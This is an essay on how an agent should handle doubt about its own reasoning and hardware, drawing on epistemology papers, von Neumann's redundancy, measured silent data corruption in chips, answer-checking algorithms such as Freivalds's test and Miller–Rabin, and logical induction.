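Another response to Christensen is that evidence of this kind cannot make it rational to abandon correct reasoning. *Rationality's Fixed Point* (Titelbaum 2015) defends the Fixed Point Thesis, which holds that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves failures of rationality. Misleading evidence can make a false belief about most subjects reasonable, but Titelbaum argues that it can never do so for beliefs about what rationality requires, at least where someone could work out the truth without observing the world.

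He starts from a principle that most philosophers accept: it is irrational to hold a belief while also believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose, then, that an agent's situation requires her to believe something, but also permits her to think that the belief is forbidden. Consider the permitted state of mind in which she thinks this. If that state leaves out the required belief, it is not permitted after all. If it includes the belief, she believes something while thinking that she rationally shouldn't, which the principle rules out. So no situation of this kind can arise. (Titelbaum needs further argument to extend the result to other mistakes about rationality.)

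Titelbaum applies the thesis to arithmetic. Greg and Ben are equally good at it, and they work on the same problem from the same information. Greg gets the right answer, but Ben makes a mistake. Titelbaum thinks Greg should keep his answer when they discover that they disagree, though many philosophers would tell both to suspend judgement. If disagreement with one equal could change Greg's mind, then a thousand expert mathematicians could persuade him that the information had supported the wrong answer, which would be a false belief about what rationality requires. Titelbaum concludes that Greg shouldn't defer to the thousand experts or to Ben.

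It is hard to believe that someone should ignore a thousand expert mathematicians about a sum. But Titelbaum's argument does show that if an agent may doubt a logical truth, it may also break the corresponding rule of reasoning. An agent that may doubt "if all humans are mortal, then Socrates is mortal" (taking it for granted that he is human) may also be more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates is. The philosophers Daniel Garber and Ellery Eells built versions of probability theory that allow doubt about some logical truths, but even these require certainty about the simplest part of logic, which deals with "and", "or" and "not". Titelbaum argues that a theory with no such requirement would place no constraints on reasoning at all.

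The thesis is less helpful to an agent that has to allow for hardware errors. Titelbaum's argument deals in belief, disbelief and suspended judgement, and Greg could keep believing his answer while his credence fell from 1 to 0.999. Titelbaum does conclude that Greg shouldn't budge, but the argument supports this less directly than it supports keeping the belief. Greg also doesn't know that he is the one who reasoned correctly. Suppose two chips have checked 239,427 and disagree. By Titelbaum's rule, the chip that calculated correctly should keep its answer, but this doesn't help an agent that can't tell which chip did so. Titelbaum replies that the rule applies only to people who reasoned correctly, and that other rules determine who did. This seems a fair account of where Ben went wrong, but an engineer could not build a machine to follow the rule, because the machine would have to reconsider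 only its wrong answers.

### Sure of the theorem, unsure of the proof

Declan Smithies agrees with Christensen about people but not about ideal agents. *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (Smithies 2015) argues that full rationality requires certainty about every logical truth, though not knowledge of every fact about the world. Smithies borrows an example from Christensen's earlier work. Kelly knows that she is near a grizzly cub, and that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but she fails to conclude that she is in danger. Cherry also fails to conclude that Kelly is in danger, but she hasn't reasoned badly as Kelly has, because she doesn't know that Kelly is near a cub. An agent with no lapses like Kelly's would be logically omniscient. Going from one obvious inference to every theorem, however long its proof, is a big step, but Smithies is describing an ideal that he doesn't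 expect anyone to reach.

Smithies distinguishes between having good reason to believe something and believing it in a good way. In his view, the truth of a theorem gives everyone the best possible reason to be certain of it, even someone who has only guessed. The guesser's fault is that they would have guessed a falsehood just as readily. The report about Jocko's drug doesn't weaken the reason for T, but it stops an ordinary person from being certain of T in a good way, because that person would have dismissed the report just as confidently after a faulty proof. An ideal agent's reasoning tracks the logical facts perfectly, so she would not have made that mistake. She can therefore stay certain of T and infer that she has not been misled about it.

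Smithies accepts that, by ordinary standards, which allow for human limits, a person should lower their credence in T. Similarly, he thinks that a person given fifty theorems and fifty falsehoods, all too complicated to tell apart, should have a credence of 0.5 in each. So he treats the drugged reasoner and the person who can't do the logic as the same kind of agent, one whose reasoning is not sensitive enough to logic for certainty to be reasonable. Any machine that anyone could build would also be an agent of this kind. His dispute with Christensen is about whether the axiom describes an ideal, and it leaves open what credences a real agent should have.

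Smithies's ideal agent does not have to be certain that she is ideal. If the evidence suggests that she was drugged, she should think that she probably made a reasoning error but happened to reach a true conclusion. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, finds this hard to accept. He imagines Dr. Smart, a brilliant logician who writes a perfect proof and then learns that someone had slipped her a drug that probably impaired her logical reasoning while she worked. On Smithies's view, if she is an ideal reasoner, she should think that her proof is probably flawed but its conclusion is undoubtedly true, so she must regard herself as lucky. Her supposed luck becomes incredible if this happens repeatedly. If such flawed proofs reach a true conclusion half the time, then after twenty of them she would have to believe that she had beaten odds of about a million to one.

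She could escape by taking the twenty successes as evidence that the drug had not affected her, but then she would be like the driver who checks the fuel gauge against itself. Smithies can insist that her certainty about each theorem comes from logic and does not depend on luck. That position is consistent, but it means that her opinion of her own reasoning never affects her confidence in its results.

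Skipper also objects to how Smithies distinguishes having good reasons for a belief from holding it in a good way. Normally, someone who has good reasons for a belief could at least in principle hold it in a good way. If a baseball fan has strong evidence that his team will win but believes it out of wishful thinking, he can correct this by attending to the evidence. The ordinary reasoner with a flawless proof and a drug report has no similar mistake to correct, because the evidence itself prevents him from believing the conclusion in a good way. Skipper allows that this principle may have exceptions, and the objection from luck seems stronger.

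Christensen's position does not satisfy Skipper either. He objects that if ideals conflict, some agents ought to do things that they cannot do together, even if they reason perfectly. Saying only that Dr. Smart must violate some ideal also leaves open which one. Skipper thinks it is clear that she should give up certainty about the theorem, and that if Christensen adds this, little remains of the claim that ideal rationality requires such certainty. Skipper suggests, only in outline, that logic governs which steps of reasoning are acceptable but sets no particular level of confidence in the results. A chip designer might like this view, since it amounts to specifying what the circuit should do and leaving open how far to trust a given output.

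### Moving the doubt to another sentence

Smithies's ideal agent in effect separates "2 + 2 = 4" from "my belief that 2 + 2 = 4 was formed reliably". In *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3*, Yudkowsky similarly separated the truth of the sum from his own belief in it. He could not conceive of a situation that would make 2 + 2 = 4 false, but he could easily describe one that would convince him it was false, such as putting two earplugs next to two others and finding three.

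An agent can have a credence of 1 in the sum and 0.99 in its own reliability without breaking any axiom of probability. The sentence about reliability describes a physical process that could have succeeded or failed, so any credence in it is allowed.

An agent that is certain of its arithmetic can coherently suspect that its adder is unreliable, but not that an answer it can see is wrong. Suppose the agent sees its adder output 4 for 2 + 2. If it is also certain that 2 + 2 = 4, it must be certain that the output is correct. It must therefore give zero credence to Christensen's M, the claim that a mistake has led it to a false belief. With a copy on another chip, this difficulty arises only after the agent has seen the copy's answer. Before then, it can be certain of the sum and still unsure what the copy will report.

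The doubt that remains also has no effect on what the agent does. A bet on whether 2 + 2 = 4 pays out based on the sum, whether or not the adder is working. Smithies accepts that, by ideal standards, the person in Christensen's example should stake their house against a nickel on the theorem. Similarly, an agent deciding whether to rewrite itself based on a calculation could record a 1% doubt about its hardware and still act exactly as if it had none.

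Garber's approach suggests an alternative, in which the agent treats "T" as a string of symbols and asks how likely the string is to express a truth, given that the agent seems to have a proof and may have been drugged. Its credence can then fall below 1, and it can act accordingly. Christensen has two objections. First, the approach still requires certainty about the simplest logical truths, and he sees no reason why proofs of these should be immune to Jocko's drug. Second, it makes the quality of the reasoning irrelevant. If one person proves something flawlessly and another blunders into the same conclusion, and both have the same evidence about their reliability, the approach counts their beliefs as equally rational, though the first has surely reasoned better. The second objection matters to a philosopher assessing rationality, but it should matter less to an agent deciding what to do,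 which can only rely on proofs that seem correct to it.

### Reasoning as an instrument

People know how to handle an unreliable thermometer, so perhaps an agent should treat its own reasoning in the same way. Schoenfield, in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, examines this idea. Suppose an instrument reports either that a claim is true or that it is false, and is equally reliable in both cases. If p is the credence before the reading and r the probability that the instrument is right, then after it reports "true" the credence should be

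p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)).

The table applies this to a calculation that reports that 239,427 is not prime.

| Reliability of the calculation | Result, starting from a credence of 0.84 | Result, starting from a credence of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.9998 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.979 | 1 |
| 0.5 (no better than chance) | 0.84 | 1 |

In the middle column, the agent returns to its prior credence when it discovers that the calculation was worthless. In the last column, nothing it learns about the calculation changes its credence. Christensen had also noticed that if the probability of T is 1, it remains 1 given any evidence, including evidence about Jocko's coffee.

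Schoenfield's main example is a cargo pilot flying to Philadelphia, whose employer asks whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. Her credence that she does is 0.5. She reads the dials, knowing that they strongly support one answer or the other, and works out that she has enough. Ground control then tells her that she has been suffering from hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that leaves pilots no better than chance at such reasoning while everything seems normal to them. It seems her credence should return to 0.5. But under standard theory, she knew from the start what the dials would support, so the hypoxia is irrelevant and she should stay confident.

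Schoenfield finds a problem with the apparent solution of treating the pilot's reasoning as an instrument, if the instrument reports which answer the dials make it rational to believe. To fall back to 0.5, the pilot must have started at 0.5 on that question. Her confidence about the fuel, given the dials, should follow her opinion about what the dials support, so before she reasons it should also be 0.5. But then the dials alone support neither answer, and a pilot who had thought this through could no longer conclude that they supported one. Schoenfield attributes the problem to using "rational" both for what the instrument measures and for the rules for using it.

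Schoenfield's tentative solution is to give the pilot two kinds of credence. Her instantaneous credence is what she would say if asked for an answer within a few seconds, and her reflective credence is what she would say after careful, unlimited thought. Before she reasons, her instantaneous credence is 0.5, because she does not know what reflection would tell her. Reasoning gives her that information, and she trusts the result until she hears about the hypoxia. Schoenfield offers this as a rough model of what people like the pilot are doing, and doesn't claim that it applies to ideal agents.

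This model comes close to the shared description that the two problems seemed to need, because the gap between these two credences is logical uncertainty and hypoxia is a hardware fault. In the formula, p is the instantaneous credence, which is 0.84 for 239,427, and r represents the condition of the brain or chip. The agent still has to get p and r from different sources, since p comes from some theory of how to guess at mathematics and r comes from evidence about the machine.

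The agent also has to apply the formula, presumably on the same chip. Schoenfield sees no regress here, because she would treat only some complex reasoning as an instrument reading and would not treat simpler inferences that way. That is sensible for a pilot, whose simple inferences may still be reliable when her complicated ones fail. But a particle can strike a chip during an easy multiplication as well as a hard one, so an agent that doubts its chip has to trust some of its steps without any special reason to think them safe.

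Within those limits, the problem of hardware error depends on the problem of logical uncertainty, but not the reverse. An agent that fully trusts its chip can still be unsure about 239,427 before it has done the division. But an agent that starts with a credence of 1 in every truth of arithmetic can't use the formula to express doubt about its own sums, however bad its chip. To allow for the neutrino, it must already have the kind of credences that a theory of logical uncertainty is meant to supply.

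## Does the cure for faulty hardware also cure logical ignorance?

Two problems with different causes can still have the same remedy. An obvious candidate is redundancy, doing a computation several times and comparing the results. In MIRI's interview, Yudkowsky mentioned redundancy and checks together as the straightforward way to deal with noisy processors. But the two are different remedies, and only checking an answer helps much when an agent has not had time to work something out.

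### Three machines and a vote

Von Neumann gave the classic account of redundancy in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, printed in 1956. He considered machines made of simple parts, each of which gives the wrong output with some fixed probability ε. If nothing corrects these errors, they accumulate. A memory cell that has to renew its bit at every step will occasionally flip it, and after s steps its advantage over a coin toss is multiplied by (1 − 2ε)ˢ. If ε is one in a thousand, nine-tenths of the advantage is gone after about 1,150 steps. Gács (1986) concludes more generally that a machine must actively maintain whatever it stores, so reliable computing with unreliable parts requires a great many of them working in parallel.

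Von Neumann's first remedy was to build three copies of a machine, give them the same input, and pass their outputs to a part that reports the majority answer. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, with probability 3η²(1 − η), or if all three are, with probability η³. The total is 3η² − 2η³, or about 3η² when η is small.

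The part that counts the votes can also fail. If it does so with probability ε, the final output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The machine's error rate can't be lower than ε, however reliable the three copies are, because its answer passes through a final part with error rate ε.

Repetition is extremely effective if the vote counter is perfect. The table assumes that each copy errs once in a million runs, independently of the others.

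| Copies | Wrong copies needed for a wrong majority | Probability of a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 2 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 5 | 3 | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 7 | 4 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ |

With seven copies, for example, there are 35 ways to choose the four that fail, each with a probability of about 10⁻²⁴, so the total probability is about 3.5 × 10⁻²³. Yudkowsky's figure of 2⁻⁶⁴ is about 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰, so five copies are too few and seven are more than enough. Seven copies take seven times as much computing, or about four times as much if the agent runs them one after another and stops when four agree. The vote counter has to be just as reliable, though. If it errs once in 10¹² votes, seven copies are only about four times as reliable as three.

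Adding more vote counters only helps if something reliable combines their outputs. Von Neumann avoided combining them at all. His second scheme, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of wires so that no single part can spoil the result. If at least 93% of the wires in a bundle carry a pulse, the bundle means "yes". If at most 7% do, it means "no", and anything in between counts as a malfunction. At intervals, the machine mixes the wires at random and takes majority votes among groups of three. If the voting parts worked perfectly, this would bring a bundle that had slipped to 90% back up to about 97%.

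Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds, and parts that fail once in 200 operations. To run for eight hours between errors with this method, the computer would need bundles of about 14,000 wires. His first scheme needed even more parts, because it tripled the machine again for every step in the longest chain of operations. A chain of 160 steps would multiply the number of parts by about 2 × 10⁷⁶. Modern chips fail so rarely that an agent can run a whole program several times and vote once at the end, but the last part is still a problem. A self-modifying agent eventually has to write one new program into memory, and whatever writes it can fail.

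### Seven copies of a guess

Suppose the agent has no time to factor 239,427 and relies on the rule of thumb that a number is prime if it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. It runs this rule on seven perfect chips, and all seven wrongly output "prime".

The table's arithmetic doesn't apply here because it multiplies the copies' error probabilities, which is valid only if the copies fail independently. If one copy of the rule is wrong about a number, so are the other six. Only about one in five numbers of this size with those last digits is prime, so a verdict of "prime" has about a 0.8 chance of being wrong, whether it comes from one copy or seven. The vote does protect against chip errors, so the agent can be almost certain of what its rule of thumb implies about 239,427, but the vote gives it no more information about whether the number is prime.

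The copies don't have to be identical. The agent could have each of its seven chips test whether the number is divisible by a different prime from 2 to 17. This reduces logical ignorance, but a majority vote is now the wrong way to combine the results. If only the chip testing 3 finds a factor, "prime" wins by six votes to one. That one result should settle the matter, because a factor proves that the number is not prime, while the six failures to find one prove little.

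Hardware error and logical uncertainty call for opposite responses to disagreement. If one of seven identical programs disagrees with the other six, it has probably suffered a fault, and the agent should ignore it. But if the seven programs use different methods, the one that disagrees may be the only one that has found the answer. An agent that suspects both its chips and its methods can't choose between these responses by counting votes. It can, however, check an answer directly, for example by dividing 239,427 by 3 to see whether there is a remainder.

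Repetition can also make logical ignorance worse by using up time the agent could have spent thinking. Trial division has to try divisors up to a number's square root. In the same total time, an agent that runs it seven times can therefore handle numbers only one forty-ninth as large as an agent that runs it once.

### How often processors err

Companies with very large numbers of computers have measured how often chips give wrong answers with no sign of trouble, a fault engineers call silent data corruption. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, tested hundreds of thousands of machines at Facebook (now Meta) and found hundreds of processors that did this. On one of them, core 59 always gave 0 as the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156, although it handled 1.1⁵² correctly. A program that used the same operation to work out file sizes treated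 some files as empty and left them out of a database, and the machine's logs recorded nothing unusual.

Google found the same kind of fault. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) calls the affected processor cores "mercurial". Issue #273 of *SRE Weekly*, a newsletter for engineers who run large systems, quotes Google's estimate of "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines".

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about one chip in a thousand at Google silently corrupts data because of a manufacturing defect that factory tests missed. Across eleven computing platforms, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, and newer generations were not much better. The paper treats these rates as a lower bound. In tests, the median defective processor gave a wrong output about once in 51 days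 of running, and the median defective machine-learning chip did so about once in 45 days.

Meta (2025) also reports silent corruption in about one device per thousand, compared with one per million for bit flips like those caused by cosmic rays. The interviewer's neutrino is therefore an example of the rarer kind of hardware error. Most silent errors these companies see come from chips that were defective when made or wore out early.

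Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored the graphics processors (GPUs) on which the Chinese company ByteDance trains language models. Their system found 18 incidents of silent corruption in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million hours. If we treat Google's median as an average, its figures imply about one wrong output per 1.2 million chip-hours across good and bad chips. The two counts measure slightly different things, but both suggest that a one-in-a-million chance of error is a reasonable guess for an hour's run on a randomly chosen chip. The assumption that errors are independent is much less realistic.

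### When the copies fail together

The same chips fail again and again. Mitra and colleagues describe the errors as "recidivist", and Lei and colleagues traced all 18 incidents to permanent faults in 13 GPUs. Suppose, roughly in line with Google's figures, that one chip in a thousand is defective and that a defective chip errs in one run in a thousand. A randomly chosen chip still errs once in a million runs on average, but how much it helps to repeat a calculation depends on whether the copies run on the same chip or on different ones.

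| Where the copies run | Three copies | Seven copies |
|---|---|---|
| On different chips | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| On one chip, which errs at random if defective | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| On one chip, which always errs on the same inputs if defective | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

Seven runs on one chip miss the 2⁻⁶⁴ target by a wide margin even if the errors are random. If the errors repeat on the same inputs, running the program again doesn't help. Core 59 would have given the same zero seven times, just as seven copies of the rule of thumb classified 239,427 as prime.

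Actual faults often lie between the last two rows. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance. When they replayed the work that had exposed each fault, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others about once in 100 million replays. Some GPUs erred only when the input numbers fell within a certain range. Synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices, and about 40% of the faults appeared only after around a year of use. On two GPUs, heavy monitoring made the errors less frequent, presumably because it changed the timing of the work. So an agent can't test its chip once and trust it from then on.

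These findings matter for engineers who repeat calculations on the same device to catch errors. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) protect language-model training partly by running one vulnerable part of each step twice on the same hardware and comparing the results. They assume that a passing fault won't affect both runs identically, and they tested the method with passing faults they introduced themselves. The comparison can also catch a permanent fault that shows up only occasionally (Lei and colleagues use a similar one for that purpose), but it would miss a fault like core 59's. Meta avoids this weakness by repeating randomly chosen training steps on different machines.

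Even different machines may share a fault. Three Pentiums gave Professor Nicely the same wrong quotient, so a vote among them would not have caught the error. Von Neumann, who foresaw this kind of problem, called his assumption of a constant error probability "unrealistic" and warned that without random mixing, a multiplexed machine might retain and perpetuate its errors.

Voting corrects errors that the copies don't share, but this does not quite separate hardware error from logical uncertainty, because copies can share a hardware fault. A particle strike affects one copy, so the others can outvote it. The Pentium's flawed table is also a hardware fault, but voting among Pentiums doesn't correct it, just as voting among copies of a bad rule of thumb doesn't correct the rule.

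### Checking the answer

The best argument for a shared cure comes from methods that test an answer without repeating the work that produced it. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a well-known example in 1977. Suppose a program has multiplied two square tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, and reports the result C. With n rows and n columns, the ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds's test is much cheaper:

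1. Choose a column r of n random entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two final columns differ, C is wrong.

If C is right, the columns always match. If C is wrong, some row of AB − C has a nonzero entry. With the rest of r fixed, changing the entry of r that multiplies this one from 0 to 1 changes the row's total, so at most one of the two values can make the total zero and hide the error. A wrong C therefore passes at most half the time.

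For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the program's answer C has 51 instead of 50. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 51), which exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the check misses the error. Two of the four possible choices of r expose it.

Each new random column halves the chance that an error goes undetected, so 64 columns reduce it to Yudkowsky's 2⁻⁶⁴. For matrices with 10,000 rows, checking with 64 columns takes about 2% as many steps as the multiplication. Seven-fold voting takes far more steps and relies on the copies failing independently.

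Freivalds's test catches a wrong product regardless of what caused the error. C could have come from a chip with a flipped bit, a flawed Pentium, a program with a typo, or an unproven shortcut that the agent used because it had no time for the full calculation. In the last case, the agent's doubt about C is logical uncertainty, and the test reduces it just as it reduces doubt about the chip. This is a counterexample to the claim that the two problems always need separate remedies, even though their causes differ.

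Engineers use variants of this test. Lei and colleagues compare row sums, which is equivalent to making r a column of ones. Without random entries, the check can miss two errors that cancel out. The team also had to deal with rounding, which Freivalds's argument ignores. Language-model training stores numbers with so few digits that rounding can hide a fault, so they summed the more precise values the chip keeps during multiplication. They repeated suspicious calculations before reporting a fault. The whole system slowed training by 0.86%. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) proposes a similar check that tests a compressed summary of AB − C without recomputing AB.

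*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) turned the idea into a general theory. A program checker receives a program, an input and the program's answer. If the program is correct on all inputs, the checker should accept the answer, and if this particular answer is wrong, it should reject it. The user sets in advance a tiny upper limit on the probability that the checker fails at either task. This guarantee covers one answer at a time, whereas formal verification shows before a program runs that it is correct for every input, according to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants.

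A checker may also run the program it is checking on further inputs. Suppose the program classifies two networks as different, meaning that no renaming of the points in one turns it into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles the names of its points, and runs the program to test whether the result matches the first network. If the networks really are different, a correct program will always give the right answer. If they are the same, the shuffled network contains no clue to which one the checker picked, so the program can give the expected answer only half the time. Twenty rounds reduce the chance of missing a wrong answer to about one in a million. The checker does not need its own method for comparing networks, so it is useful when the program relies on a heuristic that nobody has proved correct.

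Even a good check can miss an error if it runs on the chip that made the error, because the same fault can hide it. SRE Weekly quotes a case from Google in which a core made mistakes in AES, a standard encryption method. The core's encryption and decryption errors cancelled out, so it could correctly decrypt data it had encrypted, but other machines got "gibberish" from the same data. The agent should therefore run the check on another chip, ideally one of a different design.

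A check also detects a wrong answer without supplying the right one. Rerunning the program on another chip will usually correct an answer caused by a chip error, but if the agent relied on a bad shortcut, the other chip will produce the same wrong answer, and the agent will still need a better method or more time.

### A test more reliable than its machine

In primality testing, an agent can reduce its logical uncertainty until it is smaller than its doubt about the hardware. The Miller–Rabin test, which Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed in the 1970s, works on an odd number n as follows:

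1. Divide n − 1 by 2 until an odd number d is left. Let s be the number of divisions.
2. Choose a random base a between 2 and n − 2, and find the remainder when aᵈ is divided by n.
3. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, n passes this round.
4. Otherwise, square the remainder and divide by n again, up to s − 1 times. If the remainder n − 1 ever appears, n passes. If it doesn't, n is certainly not prime.

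A prime passes every round. A composite number, meaning one with factors other than 1 and itself, passes for at most a quarter of the possible bases, so its chance of passing k rounds is at most 4⁻ᵏ.

The number 239,427 fails with base 2. Since n − 1 is 2 × 119,713, s is 1 and there is only one remainder to examine. Because 9 divides 239,427, this remainder and 2 to the power 119,713 both leave 2 when divided by 9. The numbers 1 and 239,426 leave 1 and 8, so the remainder is neither of them. The computer can calculate the remainder directly, without using the factor 9.

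A composite number's chance of passing ten rounds is below one in a million, the fault rate assumed for the chip, and its chance of passing 32 rounds is at most 2⁻⁶⁴. The agent's remaining doubt also depends on how likely the number was to be composite in the first place. With a starting credence of 0.16 that the number is prime, the odds against primality are about five to one, so the remaining doubt after k rounds is at most about five times 4⁻ᵏ. Twelve rounds bring this below one in a million as well. From then on, most of the agent's doubt is about its chip, and further rounds on the same chip hardly help.

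Trial division never mistakes a composite number for a prime if the chip works, but for large numbers it takes far longer than a quick test with a small chance of error. If faults occur at a steady rate, a method that takes a thousand times as long is about a thousand times as likely to suffer one. The quick test can therefore deserve more trust. This matters for a criterion of action that relies on proofs, because an agent that accepts only methods that would be certain on a perfect machine may get a less reliable answer.

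Still, the Miller–Rabin bound depends on the hardware to supply random bases. If a fault makes the random-number generator produce 2 every time, the number 2,047 will pass however many rounds the agent runs, although it equals 23 × 89. The fault reduces the test to something like the rule of thumb about last digits, and seven copies with the same fault would all give the same wrong answer.

Hardware faults also affect the two possible verdicts differently. If the number is composite, each round with a new base is another chance to expose it, so a fault that spoils one round may do no harm. But if the number is prime, a fault in any round can produce a false verdict of "composite", so running more rounds increases that risk. The agent can quickly check a "composite" verdict by using another chip to repeat only the round the number failed. The base from that round serves as a certificate, which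 is evidence that lets someone confirm an answer without repeating the search that found it.

### Answers without certificates

Checking answers is a remedy for both hardware error and logical uncertainty only when checking is much easier than finding the answer. For example, a factor is a good certificate that a number is composite, because finding one can take an enormous search but confirming it takes a single division. Many other questions have no known certificate of manageable size.

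Chess illustrates the difference. If someone claims that White can force checkmate in two moves, a patient reader can check the claim by going through Black's possible replies. Checking a forced win in forty moves the same way might require going through up to 10⁵⁹ lines of play, if Black has thirty possible replies to each move. A strong player may be right that the position is winning without having a short proof.

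The value of a self-modification is more like the forty-move win than like a matrix product. To estimate it, the agent has to consider what its successor would do in many situations and how well those actions would turn out. If the successor is smarter than the agent, the agent can't predict those actions in detail. A checker would also need a definition of the right answer, which here depends on what the world will be like as well as on what follows from the agent's beliefs. If two estimates of a rewrite's value differ, there may be no quick calculation that shows which is better. The agent could run the successor and see what happens, but that doesn't help it decide whether to make a change it can't reverse.

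The agent can check some parts of the decision. It can compare the successor's stored program with the intended one, bit by bit. If someone offers a proof that the successor has a certain property, a small program can check the proof line by line on as many chips as the agent likes. The check works however the proof was found, even if it was a lucky guess on a broken machine. A proof therefore protects against both faulty hardware and logical ignorance, which is a good reason for Yudkowsky to have built his early criterion of action around proofs. But this protection is available only when a proof exists and is short enough to check, and the Löbian obstacle rules out the proof the agent most wants, a general proof of its successor's soundness.

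The agent has a better remedy for hardware error alone. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have known how to produce a short proof, checkable by a much weaker machine, that a computer ran a long program as written. Producing the proof takes a lot of extra computing, and its security rests on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for a cheat to solve. The agent could require such a proof with its estimate of a rewrite's value. The proof would be strong evidence that the estimate was what the program specified, but the estimate would still be poor if the program used a poor rule of thumb.

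## Do theories of logical uncertainty allow for a machine that errs?

To allow for faults in its chip, an agent needs credences below 1 in mathematical statements and some reason to choose one credence over another. Theories of logical uncertainty are meant to supply both. They can help with hardware error only if they still work when the machine running them makes mistakes.

### Good, Hacking and the price of a digit

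*Logical Induction* traces the problem at least as far back as the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. By the rules of probability, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is 7. In classical logic, every statement implies every mathematical truth, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies that the digit is 7. Anyone who obeys the rules must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Good proposed a weaker rule that a limited reasoner could follow.

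In *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking (2012) discusses a case from the statistician L. J. Savage. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi can obey the theory of personal probability only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than they could win. Hacking suggests that the rules about logical truths should apply to people only when they know the relevant logical facts. Someone who has not worked out the digit may then have a credence of 0.1 that it is 7.

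Hacking's rule is stated in terms of what the reasoner knows, which implicitly assumes that the reasoner's hardware works correctly. Nobody can know a falsehood, so the rule never requires certainty about one. But a machine can't test directly whether it knows something. A programmer would have to replace "I know this" with a condition the machine can check, such as "my theorem prover has printed this", and then one flipped bit could cause the rule to require certainty about a false statement.

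Hacking's suggestion also leaves open how much credence to give a claim before finding a proof. The most developed answer is logical induction, which five MIRI researchers published in 2016. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a shorter account.

### A market in sentences

Logical induction treats credences as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If an agent's credence that 239,427 is prime is 0.16, anyone may buy a share in that sentence from the agent, or sell one to it, for 16 cents. The agent sets new prices each "day". A day is a stage of computation, and later days allow more computing.

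The usual argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted that this standard is too strict for a limited reasoner, since a bookmaker can win by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains the new criterion as a weaker ban on Dutch books. A bookmaker with limited computing power should not be able to win unlimited money unless it also risks unlimited losses.

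The definition has four parts:

1. A deductive process supplies theorems. Each day it publishes a finite list of sentences, which includes everything on the earlier lists. For example, the list for day n might contain every theorem that Peano Arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.
2. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on a given day if it makes every sentence on that day's list true and obeys the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may still contain contradictions that nobody has had time to find.
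3. A trader is a program that uses the prices so far to decide how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. Its running time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change continuously with prices, so it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents.
4. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, never falls below some fixed loss but has no upper limit.

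A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem first appears on the list on day 10, then on day 9 the trader's nine shares are worthless in some plausible world, for a loss of $4.50. From day 10, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is $5 ahead that day and $50 ahead after 100 days. It never risked more than $4.50 and its profit grows without limit, so these prices fail the criterion.

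The algorithm in *Logical Induction* finds suitable prices by simulating the traders. It gives each trader a budget, combines their orders into a single "trading firm", and searches for prices at which the firm has almost nothing to gain. Such prices exist because the firm's orders change continuously with the prices. If the firm would buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, there is a price in between at which it does neither. On day n, the algorithm limits the firm's possible gain to 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so the firm never makes more than a dollar in total. The firm is built so that it would exploit the market if any single trader could, so no trader can exploit the market.

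### One sentence over time

Suppose the digit of pi in position 10^1,000,000 is 3. The price of the false sentence "the digit of pi in position 10^1,000,000 is 7" could still be anything on the first few days, because the criterion doesn't limit how bad a price can be on any particular day.

In the meantime, the deductive process settles similar sentences about earlier digits. If those sentences had cost 50 cents each, a trader could have sold ten of them for $5 and paid out about $1. Traders can repeat this with more and more digits until such prices fall to about 10 cents. So if there is no efficient way to predict remote digits, 10 cents is roughly where our sentence should stand while its proof is still out of reach. (Strictly, the theorem is about an endless sequence of such sentences, and it doesn't say how far along the sequence the prices become good.)

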